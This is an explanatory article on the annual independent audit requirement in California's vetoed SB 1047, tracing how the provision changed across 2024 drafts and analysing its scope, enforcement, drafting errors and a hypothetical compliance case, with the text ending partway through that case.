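# The annual independent audit requirement in California's SB 1047

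## What SB 1047 was and what a compliance audit is

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. The audit provision, Section 22603(e), would have required every company that trained such a model to hire an outside auditor each year, starting 1 January 2026, to check whether the company was meeting the bill's safety requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no SB 1047 audit took place. Any account of how one would have worked is therefore an interpretation of the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed and sent to the governor.

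Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill and introduced it on 7 February 2024. Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern joined as coauthors. Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, sponsored the bill, which in California means that they promoted it from outside the legislature. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, stated that the bill aimed to make a "small handful of companies" take reasonable care that their models did not cause severe harm.

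The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, before the Assembly had added a mandatory audit. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day. These counts come from the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and match those published by CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports an Assembly vote of 41–9, which does not match the record. On 29 September Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost without regard to how people would use them. The legislature did not override the veto.

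### Covered models and critical harms

The audit requirement would have applied only to developers of "covered models." Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, through an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the number of operations is a rough measure of how much went into the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on new data, would also have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation.

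Those numbers were high for 2024. In June of that year, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models then in existence were at roughly a tenth of the operation threshold. By that estimate, legislators were writing an audit rule for models that nobody had trained yet. Start-ups and university researchers were far below the threshold.

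The duties were aimed at "critical harm", which the bill confined to disasters that a covered model caused or "materially enabled":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
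- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An auditor would also have had no reason to look into biased hiring software or wrong medical advice, however large the model behind it, unless the consequences reached this scale.

### The duties an auditor would have checked

Section 22603 held the developer's obligations, and the audit covered compliance with that section. In outline, a developer had to:

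- protect the model, before training began, against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by well-resourced attackers;
- be able to shut down promptly both the training and every copy of the model under its control;
- write a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing the risk of critical harm, then follow it, put senior staff in charge of it, review it yearly and publish a redacted copy;
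- assess, before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, whether it could reasonably cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them;
- refrain from such use or release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- report safety incidents, such as theft of the model's weights, to the state Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them.

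Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that the bill gave high-level specifications for the protocol and left developers to design the details. But the protocol had to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the company had followed them. This may have been the most useful sentence in the section for the audit, because an auditor can hardly check whether a company has kept a promise to take safety seriously.

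The yearly audit in the enrolled text covered every requirement of section 22603, not only compliance with the protocol, as Brookings described it. An outsider could easily check some of these requirements, such as whether a company had published its protocol or sent an incident report within 72 hours. But the auditor would also have had to assess whether the company took "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, which is a legal judgement, borrowed from negligence law, about what a sensible developer would have done in the same position.

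### Compliance audits and model evaluations

SB 1047 required a compliance audit, which is an outside check on whether a company has met stated legal or internal requirements. A model evaluation, by contrast, tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. People who write about AI use "audit" for both, which causes some confusion. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) separates governance audits, which check mostly through documents that a firm meets structural and procedural requirements, from model audits, which test what the model itself can do and what harm it could cause. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes a similar distinction between evaluation, which measures what a model does, and verification, which checks whether claims about the model hold.

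Suppose a company promises in its protocol that specialists will test, before release, whether its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that it will hold the model back if it scores above a set level. The test is a model evaluation, in which the specialists question the model and score its answers. A compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the test before release, on the version it released, and by the method in the protocol. The auditor also checks whether the people responsible saw the score and, if it was too high, whether the company held the model back.

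A compliance audit can easily reach a different result from a test of the model. A developer could pass the audit despite alarming test results if it restricted access to the model as promised, while the developer of a harmless model could fail because nobody ran the test.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an auditor can turn a long safety plan into questions of this sort. One method is to break each commitment down into "controls", specific practices that either exist or do not. In the paper's mock example, the commitment is to keep a model's safety case (the company's written argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. The controls include two named employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of the threats it considers and a meeting about it after every release. The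 reviewer then tests a random selection of controls and notes any deviations. The evidence can range from an organisation chart to staff interviews and system logs, which give more assurance but take more time and carry more security risk.

Homewood and colleagues use "compliance audit" for checks against legal obligations, such as the audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act imposes on certain online platforms, and "compliance review" for checks against a company's own voluntary policy. SB 1047 would have combined the two by making the company's own plan a legal obligation. They use a separate term, "adequacy review", for assessing whether the plan is any good. Under SB 1047, compliance and adequacy would have been hard to separate, because the auditor would also have had to assess compliance with the duty of reasonable care, and a company that faithfully followed a weak protocol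 might still have failed that duty.

A dispute from February 2026 shows what a compliance question can look like in practice. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company itself had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its own safety framework required at that level, and so had broken SB 53, a later California law that requires large AI companies to publish and follow such frameworks. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

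Both sides accepted the cybersecurity rating. They disagreed about what OpenAI had promised and whether it had done it, which is what a compliance auditor would examine. But part of the dispute also concerned model evaluation. OpenAI's defence depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which the company said it could not measure definitively and assessed with proxy tests, so an auditor could not have settled the matter from the paperwork alone.

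### Why a legislature might want an outside check

Under SB 1047, a developer would have written its own protocol, run its own tests, reported its own incidents and sent the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The audit report would have been the only regular compliance document written by an outsider.

One reason to want such a document is the information gap that Homewood and colleagues describe between the people who carry out a company's safety plan and practically everyone else, including the company's own directors and most of its staff. Publishing more would close only part of the gap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish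 a conclusion, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

The other reason is that the company that profits from an early release also decides whether the model is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Some of them work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models for AI companies, so they have an interest in greater demand for outside assessment. But current and former employees of AI companies made the same complaint while the bill was before the legislature. They wrote in an open letter that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June 2024 analysis with that letter.

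As far as the public could tell, AI companies had a mixed record of keeping voluntary safety commitments. Leading companies made such commitments to the White House in 2023, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 of them on their follow-through. On the commitment to report publicly, the average was 64%, with Apple at 14% and Anthropic at 100%. A company with a low reporting score may still have done the safety work, but the public had no good way to find out. The study appeared after the veto, so California's legislators could not have relied on it, though Senator Scott Wiener had reached a similar view. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called voluntary commitments unenforceable and said that they "rarely work out well for the public."

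That is an argument for binding duties, and the bill had many of those without the audit provision. The case for adding an audit has to be that someone must notice when a company breaks a duty. SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported violations and given the Attorney General access to the full protocol on request. But a developer that broke the safety duties in section 22603 would have faced civil penalties only if the violation had caused actual harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A yearly audit could have found a skipped test or an untried shutdown procedure well before that point.

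Whether it would have done so is less certain. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields showing that employees did better work when they expected an audit, and they think outside reviews would probably make AI companies follow their plans more closely. They also warn that an auditor may go easy on a large client it wants to keep, employees may withhold what they know, and a mistaken clean report can give everyone false confidence. Nearly all of this evidence comes from accounting and other established industries, and as late as May 2025 they found no practical guidance on how to carry out such a review at a frontier AI company.

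## February to July 2024: from optional accreditation to a mandatory audit

The first version of SB 1047 did not require any company to hire an outside auditor. *Bill Texts* (2024), from the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists nine versions of the bill between its introduction on 7 February and 3 July 2024. The rules on outside audits hardly changed while the bill was in the Senate, then changed twice in two weeks. The version of 20 June would have made an auditor's approval a condition of releasing a model. The version of 3 July replaced that condition with a yearly audit requirement.

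### Self-certification and voluntary accreditation

As introduced, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (State of California, 2024) relied mainly on developers to assess their own models. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to help someone cause a critical harm. If it could, it sent its reasoning under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new office the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology. The developer was then exempt from most of the other duties, including the safety and security protocol. One way to qualify was to show that the model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly had no such capability.

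A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability had to write the protocol and send the Division a yearly certification of compliance, signed by a senior executive. The certification had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, give the test results and assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent harm even if everyone followed it. The Division would have reviewed these documents and published a summary of its findings, but no outside party had to confirm the developer's claims.

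The bill included audits only as one way to ensure that staff followed the protocol. The developer had to conduct them "including through third parties as appropriate." The bill did not specify when an outside audit would be appropriate, so in practice the developer would probably have decided. It also set no schedule for audits and required no written report.

The bill separately required the Division to set up a process for accrediting third parties for three years at a time, with possible extensions. These third parties could certify that a developer followed the Division's standards and best practices. Developers did not have to use them, and the bill attached no legal benefit to doing so. A company might still have paid for a certificate to reassure customers or to show a court after an accident, but it seems unlikely that many would have.

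Audits do not seem to have been prominent in the Senate's discussion. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a 2 April hearing, opens with a digest that mentions safeguards, a state oversight body and a public computing cluster, but not audits. The bill's 8 April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), kept the February wording on audits and accreditation.

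By 5 June two details had changed, according to the copy of that day's version on LegiPlex, another legislation tracker. The accreditation process was now explicitly "optional", which probably made no practical difference because developers had always been free to ignore it. The yearly certification now had to be made under penalty of perjury, which earlier drafts had required only for claims that a model had no hazardous capability. This second change mattered more, because an executive who knowingly signed a false certification would have risked prosecution.

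### The June certificate

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June and published its proposed amendments with its analysis. The first of these abolished the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. CalChamber had complained that developers had to claim the exemption before training, when there was no model to test. The committee accepted that this was confusing but concluded that every developer of a covered model should have to meet the bill's safety duties, which CalChamber would not have wanted. Every covered model would therefore have come under the new audit rules.

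From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available for commercial or public use. The committee made this one of the steps required before release, along with assessing whether the model could cause a critical harm and putting safeguards in place. The auditor would have certified compliance with section 22603 itself, whereas the earlier scheme covered only the Division's standards and best practices.

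This gave auditors the power to block a release. Suppose a company had finished training a model in March 2028 and its staff were satisfied with the safeguards. Under the earlier drafts, the company could have released the model on its own judgement and sent the state its certification afterwards. Under the June amendments, it would have had to wait for an accredited auditor to agree that it had met its obligations. Releasing the model without that agreement would have been unlawful, even if the model was harmless. The amendments set no deadline for the auditor's decision and no procedure for appealing against a refusal. But the company could have tried a second accredited auditor, so a lenient one might have attracted many clients.

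The wording left several practical questions open:

- **Updates.** The condition also covered "covered model derivatives", which included copies with a limited amount of fine-tuning and copies combined with other software. A developer that had certified its original model did not have to send the state a new first-release certification for each derivative, but the committee made no such exception for the auditor's certificate. Read literally, a company that updated its model every few weeks might have needed a new certificate each time, unless one certificate could cover planned updates.
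- **Internal use.** The ban on dangerous models applied to commercial or public use, whereas the certificate requirement applied before "using" a model at all. That could have included work inside the company, and perhaps even the tests that an auditor would want to see. The enrolled bill, *SB 1047*, later made clear that its ban on dangerous models did not apply to use solely for training or reasonable evaluation.
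- **Duties not yet due.** Some of the obligations in section 22603, such as reporting incidents and reevaluating safeguards every year, could arise or continue long after release. An auditor could not have certified in advance that a company had met them.
- **Renewal.** From 2028 the developer's yearly certification also had to include an accredited auditor's certificate. The amendments did not specify whether this had to be a new one each year.

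The committee also deleted the words "as appropriate" from the older clause on audits of the protocol. Without them, the clause would have made senior staff responsible for conducting audits "including through third party auditors". This duty would not have been delayed until 2028, and the auditors would not have needed accreditation. The committee may not have intended this second, earlier duty, because it described third-party audits elsewhere in its analysis as starting in 2028.

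The committee described the change to mandatory audits but gave no specific reason for it. Its general case for the bill rested on the employees' open letter and on the claim that the bill's demands were modest compared with the possible harm. It did not explain the 2028 date either, which may have been meant to give the new institutions time to prepare. The Division's supervisors would have taken their seats from January 2026, and its first rules on which models the bill covered were due by January 2027. The Division would also have had to write accreditation standards and approve some auditors before any developer could obtain a certificate.

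In the same analysis, the committee said the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI." That was correct in that no state official would have approved individual models. But the state would have approved the auditors, and from 2028 developers would have needed one of those auditors' approval to release a covered model. How much this differed from licensing would have depended largely on how much the Division's accreditation standards controlled what the auditors did, and the amendments left the Division to write those standards.

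### A board to supervise the Division

The committee explained more fully why the Division needed supervision. Its amendments gave the Division two new powers, accrediting auditors and, from 2027, adjusting the computing thresholds that defined a covered model. The committee wrote that together these powers would let the Division decide both which companies the bill applied to and "how strictly to enforce compliance." Strict accreditation standards could have left developers with few auditors and long waits for a certificate, and loose standards would have made the certificate worth little.

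The committee therefore put the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and moved it from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency. The board would have had five members at this stage. The governor would have appointed one each from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community (developers who publish models for anyone to use and modify), subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed one more. The committee hoped that this mixture of perspectives would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias." The industry seat also meant that someone from the AI industry could have helped supervise the office that accredited the industry's auditors.

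The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the amended bill 8–0. Its *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) lists the vice-chair, Joe Patterson, among the members who did not vote.

### 3 July: a yearly audit replaces the certificate

The Assembly amended the bill on 20 June and again on 3 July 2024, which makes it easy to misdate the annual audit requirement. The action history in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) shows that the 20 June amendments followed the privacy committee's vote. The Assembly Judiciary Committee then approved the bill 9–1 on 2 July, with further amendments, and the new version appeared the next day.

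LegiScan's copy of the 3 July version shows both the words removed from the 20 June version and the words that replaced them. The deletions include the certificate requirement and the accreditation scheme. In the list of documents for the developer's yearly certification, "the most recent audit report" replaces "a certificate of compliance from an accredited third-party auditor." The 20 June version must therefore still have required the certificate, which had been in the bill for thirteen days when the 3 July version removed it and introduced the yearly audit.

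Starting on 1 January 2028, still the start date, a developer would have had to retain a third-party auditor every year to examine its compliance with section 22603. The auditor could no longer hold up a release. If the auditor found that a company had skipped a safety test, the report would have included the finding, perhaps with a recommendation, and the model could have stayed on the market unless the state took action. Developers still could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they would again have made the initial judgement of that risk themselves.

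A yearly audit would also not have coincided with releases, so a company could have released a new model shortly after one audit and gone nearly a year before an outsider examined its preparations. This offered less protection than the certificate, at least for a model whose risks would appear soon after release. But developers could have planned for audits on a known cycle, and they would not have needed an auditor's approval at the most commercially sensitive moment.

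The July draft also removed state approval of auditors. Under the June scheme, the Division could have declined to renew a careless auditor's accreditation. Under the July draft, a developer could have hired any third party that "conducts audits consistent with best practices for auditors." The Division would have issued guidance on those practices and reviewed it every two years, but developers would only have had to "consider" it. The draft called for an "independent audit" without defining independence, so it did not clearly exclude a firm that also sold the developer other services.

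The bill kept the five-member Board of Frontier Models, although the Division had lost one of the two powers that the privacy committee had cited as the reason for creating the Board.

On the audit itself the July draft was more specific than the June one, which had not set out what a certificate should contain or how an auditor should reach a decision. The new report had to include:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
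- any violations the auditor found, with any recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The item on internal controls went further than a check for missing documents. For example, an auditor might have found that the company had named a head of safety but that managers routinely overruled that person.

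The developer, not the auditor, would have sent the report to the state, as an attachment to its yearly certification. That certification was due only while the model or its derivatives were in commercial or public use, or available for it. The duty to hire an auditor had no such limit, so a company that kept a covered model for internal research would have needed a yearly audit but, under this draft, would not have had to send the Division the result.

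The draft also did not require anyone to publish the report. As in every earlier version, the Division would have released "summarized findings" based on the certifications it received. It could have mentioned what the auditors found, but the draft did not require it to do so or to name the companies.

The July draft let the Attorney General act against a developer that ignored the audit requirement. Violating any requirement of section 22603 carried a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the penalty for a first missed audit could have reached $10 million. Unlike the enrolled bill, the July draft did not make this penalty depend on actual harm or an imminent threat.

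The July text gives no reason for replacing the certificate, and the privacy committee's analysis had not suggested that the change was coming. The committee had listed subjects on which Wiener had agreed to keep working, including enforcement, whistleblower protection and the structure of the board, but not auditing. The objections it quoted from CalChamber and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, did not mention auditors either, probably because both groups were responding to earlier versions. Legislators may have decided that a release should not depend on an auditor's timetable, or on an accreditation system that did not yet exist. The changes they made fit both explanations, but would also fit a wish to reduce opposition from industry.

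| Draft | Audit start date | Gate or yearly check | Who approves auditors | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 5 June | None | Neither; outside audits only "as appropriate" | Frontier Model Division, but developers need not use accredited auditors | Summary of the Division's findings from developers' certifications |
| 20 June | 1 January 2028 for the certificate | Gate: certificate needed before use or release | Frontier Model Division, supervised by the board | Same summary; certifications now include the auditor's certificate |
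| 3 July | 1 January 2028 | Yearly audit, with no gate | Nobody; the Division only issues guidance | Same summary; certifications now include the audit report, which itself stays unpublished |

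## August 2024: the audit duty in the bill that passed

The 3 July draft would have given developers until 2028 to hire their first auditor, and would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive the auditor's report. By late August, the bill no longer contained either provision. The Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11–3 on 15 August to approve SB 1047 with amendments. According to FastDemocracy's history of the bill, the Assembly amended the text on 19 August and again on 22 August, six days before passing the bill.

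Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained many of the changes. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so these are an advocate's explanations. The changes that mattered to the audit were:

- The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, in response to worries about "excessive institutional overhead." The Government Operations Agency took over three of its jobs, including writing the rules for auditors.
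- Those rules became binding, whereas the Division would only have issued guidance.
- The developer now had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send that copy to the Attorney General, instead of filing the report with the Division.
- The Attorney General could seek civil penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented something material.
- Developers faced civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin presented this as an answer to concerns about "premature enforcement."
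- Executives no longer had to sign the yearly statement of compliance under penalty of perjury.

The start date for audits moved from 1 January 2028 to 1 January 2026, and the bill contained the new date by 22 August. Calvin's overview does not mention the change. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), published on 19 August, listed the major amendments but still gave 2028 as the start.

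The date may have been brought forward because the state no longer had to accredit auditors or set up the Division first. The new date also matched the day when developers' percentage penalties would have begun to apply. But it created a problem, because developers would have had to start hiring auditors a year before the agency's rules for auditors were due on 1 January 2027.

### The audit clause in order

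The enrolled bill required a developer of a covered model to "annually retain" a third-party auditor who followed "best practices for auditors." It set no deadline for finishing the audit and did not make clear whether a company with several covered models needed one audit or several.

As in July, the bill did not link the audit to a model's release. It did require risk assessments and safeguards before release. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which had proposed the June 2024 certificate, gives the impression that the audit also had to come first. It describes SB 1047 as having required risk assessments and safeguards, subject to third-party auditing, before release.

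Unlike the July draft, the August amendments gave the auditor a right to see unredacted materials "as necessary" for the audit. These would have included the full safety and security protocol and presumably test results, security assessments and incident logs. The auditor could then have compared the full protocol with the redacted copy that the company had published. Calvin expected audits to help ensure that companies used redactions properly.

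It is less clear whether the right extended to the model itself. The word "unredacted" applies to documents, so a developer could have argued that the clause did not entitle an auditor to question the model or interview staff. With the developer's test records but without the model, an auditor could have confirmed that the tests took place but could not have rerun them. The bill also did not specify who decided what was "necessary." Refusing access would have violated section 22603, so an auditor could have recorded the refusal in the report, but had no power to make the developer hand anything over.

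The report still needed the four parts listed in the July draft: the developer's steps to comply, any noncompliance (with recommendations), the internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. It did not have to include an overall verdict, such as the opinion a financial auditor normally gives on whether the accounts give a fair picture of the company.

The bill also didn't set a minimum level of seriousness for findings. An incident report that reached the Attorney General after 80 hours instead of 72 would have belonged on the same list as a failure to run a biological-weapons test. The developer would have had no express duty to follow the auditor's recommendations or to correct a violation by a certain date. The duty it had violated would have continued to apply, and the company could no longer have claimed that it didn't know about the violation.

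The August text no longer required the developer to attach the audit report to its yearly statement of compliance. The statement still had to describe what the signing officer had reviewed and give contact details for any third parties the officer had relied on to confirm compliance. If the officer had relied on the auditor, the Attorney General would have received the auditor's contact details.

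The developer had to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. The July draft had no such rule. The requirement would have been most useful after an accident, when a court might want to know what the auditor had told the company two or three years earlier. But because the five years ran from the end of commercial or public availability, the clause set no clear period for a model that a company used only internally. The August text did close the July draft's gap in reporting on internal models by requiring a redacted copy for every covered model.

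The last paragraph of the clause stated that an auditor "shall not knowingly make a material misrepresentation" in the report. This would not have covered an auditor who repeated a false assurance from the company's staff that they believed, or one who lied about something trivial. The audit clause did not ban a developer from lying to its auditor. Withholding documents would have violated the access rule, but a misleading answer in an interview might not have violated anything in the clause.

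### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

The audit covered all of section 22603, so an auditor had to check more than compliance with the protocol. Compliance was the easier part to check. For example, if the protocol required quarterly shutdown drills, the auditor could ask for their dates.

But several duties in section 22603 had no such yardstick. The developer had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place before release and to take any other appropriate measures against critical harm. Its cybersecurity had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", including the risk from sophisticated attackers. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. An auditor who reported on compliance with the whole section had to form a view on each of these duties.

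The protocol did not avoid the problem, because the bill also required it to contain protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the duty of reasonable care.

Reasonable care was a familiar standard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had noted in its April analysis that state law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The August amendments brought the bill closer to that law by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin said the change was made because models can behave unexpectedly and developers could not foresee every harm.

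The change probably made the bill easier for developers to accept, but it may have made the audit harder. The July draft required the protocol to identify "specific tests and test results" that would be sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the model was not unreasonably dangerous. An auditor could have compared the model's results with the ones the protocol required. The enrolled bill required only a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk. Developers had to record their specific tests and results before release. Calvin justified this timing by pointing out that testing is iterative and hard to specify before training. The auditor would still have had results to examine, but not necessarily a passing standard set in advance.

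The bill did offer some help. Section 22606 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm.

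These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", and they appeared in the section on lawsuits, but an auditor would presumably have used them too. Only the second is an ordinary compliance question. The comparison with other developers would have been especially awkward. An auditor could read its client's full protocol but would normally have had only redacted versions of other developers' protocols, and no inside knowledge of how well those developers followed them. A firm that audited several developers would have known more, but confidentiality might have stopped it from using what it learned from one client in a report on another. And if every developer had a weak protocol, a comparison would have made each of them look acceptable.

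Another difficulty is that an SB 1047 auditor would have had to judge precautions against disasters that had not happened. Courts usually judge negligence after an accident, when they know what went wrong and can ask whether a sensible precaution would have prevented it. In a 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. California courts do not apply this formula mechanically, but it helps to show the auditor's problem. Suppose a $1 million safeguard might prevent a cyberattack that would do $500 million in damage. If it lowers the probability of the attack by one percentage point, it prevents $5 million of damage on average, and leaving it out looks careless. If the reduction is only 0.01 percentage points, the average falls to $50,000 and the omission looks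 sensible. With no past disasters to count, two competent auditors could easily have made estimates that far apart.

The ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" concerned the model's danger rather than the developer's effort. Under a literal reading, a developer could have taken every sensible precaution and still violated the ban if the remaining risk was too high. An auditor could hardly have assessed that risk from minutes and sign-off sheets. The auditor would have needed to judge whether the results of model evaluations were convincing, or have someone run new ones.

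The auditor's report had to assess the developer's "steps to comply" and list any noncompliance the auditor identified, but it did not have to include a finding that the developer had taken reasonable care. A cautious auditor could therefore have described the safeguards at length and listed the missed deadlines without giving an opinion on whether the model was too dangerous to release. Such audits would have been most reliable on questions that had little bearing on public safety. The agency's rules might have prevented this, but the text of section 22603 probably did not.

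### Penalties for developers

Only the Attorney General could bring a civil action under section 22606, the bill's enforcement section. The maximum penalties for a developer were still 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for any later one, as in July. The state would have calculated that cost at average cloud prices at the time of training, so a company could not have lowered its maximum penalty by training on its own cheaper machines.

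But these penalties now required harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, which a failure to hire an auditor does not normally cause. After a disaster, the Attorney General might have argued that an audit would have caught the fault in time, but proving that the missing audit caused the harm would have been hard.

The main remaining remedy for a skipped audit was a court order. The Attorney General could have asked for an injunction ordering the company to hire an auditor, or for declaratory relief, a ruling that the company had violated the law. The section also allowed attorney's fees and any other relief the court thought appropriate. A company that ignored an injunction would have risked punishment for contempt of court.

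The August amendments reversed the July draft's remedies for a missed audit where there was no harm or imminent risk. The 3 July version, as posted on LegiScan, allowed injunctions and declarations only where a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Without either, the Attorney General could have sought a fine for a missed audit but not an injunction forcing the company to hire an auditor. Under the enrolled bill, the Attorney General could have sought the injunction but not the fine. Tech Policy Press, which tracked the bill, summarised the change as narrowing "pre-harm enforcement."

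Even the injunction might have been hard to get. Calvin wrote that existing California law allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar that is "high but reachable when truly necessary." The case against a company that refused an audit after a serious security breach might have met that bar. The case would have been much weaker against a company with a good safety record that had merely let its auditor's contract lapse. A judge might have considered the legislature's express authorisation of injunctions for violations of the bill enough on its own, but the text did not make that explicit.

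The audit was still mandatory. Developers had to publish the audit report, so a missing one would have been conspicuous, and few large companies would want to defend an open violation in court. But the likely legal consequences of skipping an audit would have been mild compared with the cost and embarrassment of undergoing one.

### Penalties for auditors and errors in the text

The bill was stricter with auditors than with developers in one way, because the state could have fined auditors without showing any harm. An auditor who recklessly left the assessment of internal controls out of a report could have faced a civil penalty, while a developer that never commissioned a report could have faced one only if harm or an imminent threat followed. The penalties for auditors were much smaller, though, and Section 22606 capped them at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for any subsequent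 one and $10 million in aggregate for related violations.

At least, that seems to have been the intention. The penalty clause covered both auditors and operators of computing clusters, the large groups of connected machines used to train models, and the drafters made mistakes in combining the two groups.

The clause allowed a penalty for an auditor who violated "paragraph (6)" of the audit provision. But paragraph (6) requires the developer to publish the report and give it to the Attorney General, and the ban on misrepresentation is in paragraph (7). The mistake would probably have had little effect, because the clause also covered an auditor who "intentionally or with reckless disregard" violated any other paragraph, and a knowing misrepresentation is an intentional violation.

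The error in the amounts is more troublesome. The $50,000 maximum applies to "a first violation of Section 22604", and section 22604 contains the duties of computing cluster operators, such as finding out who their customers are. An auditor would not violate it by writing a false report. Read literally, the clause made auditors liable for a civil penalty but gave no figure for their first offence. A court could have dealt with this in several ways:

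- It could have applied the $50,000 maximum to auditors as well, treating the reference to section 22604 as a slip. The bill asked for a liberal interpretation that would serve its purposes, which favours this reading.
- It could have refused to impose a penalty for a first offence, on the ground that a law should state penalties clearly.
- It could have held that only the $10 million aggregate limit applied. This would have left an auditor worse off for a first offence than for a second, which the legislature can hardly have wanted.

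The audit provision itself contained a third wrong reference. It required auditors to follow regulations issued under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 of the Government Code, which concerned the computing thresholds for covered models. The rules for audits were in subdivision (e), which named the audits it applied to, so a court would probably have worked out what the legislature meant.

LegiPlex's comparison of the last two versions shows all three errors in the text of 22 August, so they remained in the bill through the final votes in both houses. The legislature often corrects such errors in a later bill, and it would have had more than a year to do so before the first audits.

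The Attorney General could also seek damages and injunctions for any violation of the bill, and section 22606 did not limit these to developers, so an auditor could face them as well as penalties. For a small specialist firm, such a lawsuit could have been far more serious than a $50,000 fine.

### An invented case: a $150 million model

This hypothetical case is based only on the enrolled text. Suppose a company, Larkfield, trains a model during 2025 using more than 10^26 operations, and the computing costs $150 million. In its safety and security protocol, Larkfield promises that outside biologists will test whether the model can help with weapons before it is released, and will repeat the test if the company trains the model further. The biologists run the test in January 2026 and find nothing alarming. In February, Larkfield trains the model further to improve its scientific answers,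 and it releases the updated model on 2 March.

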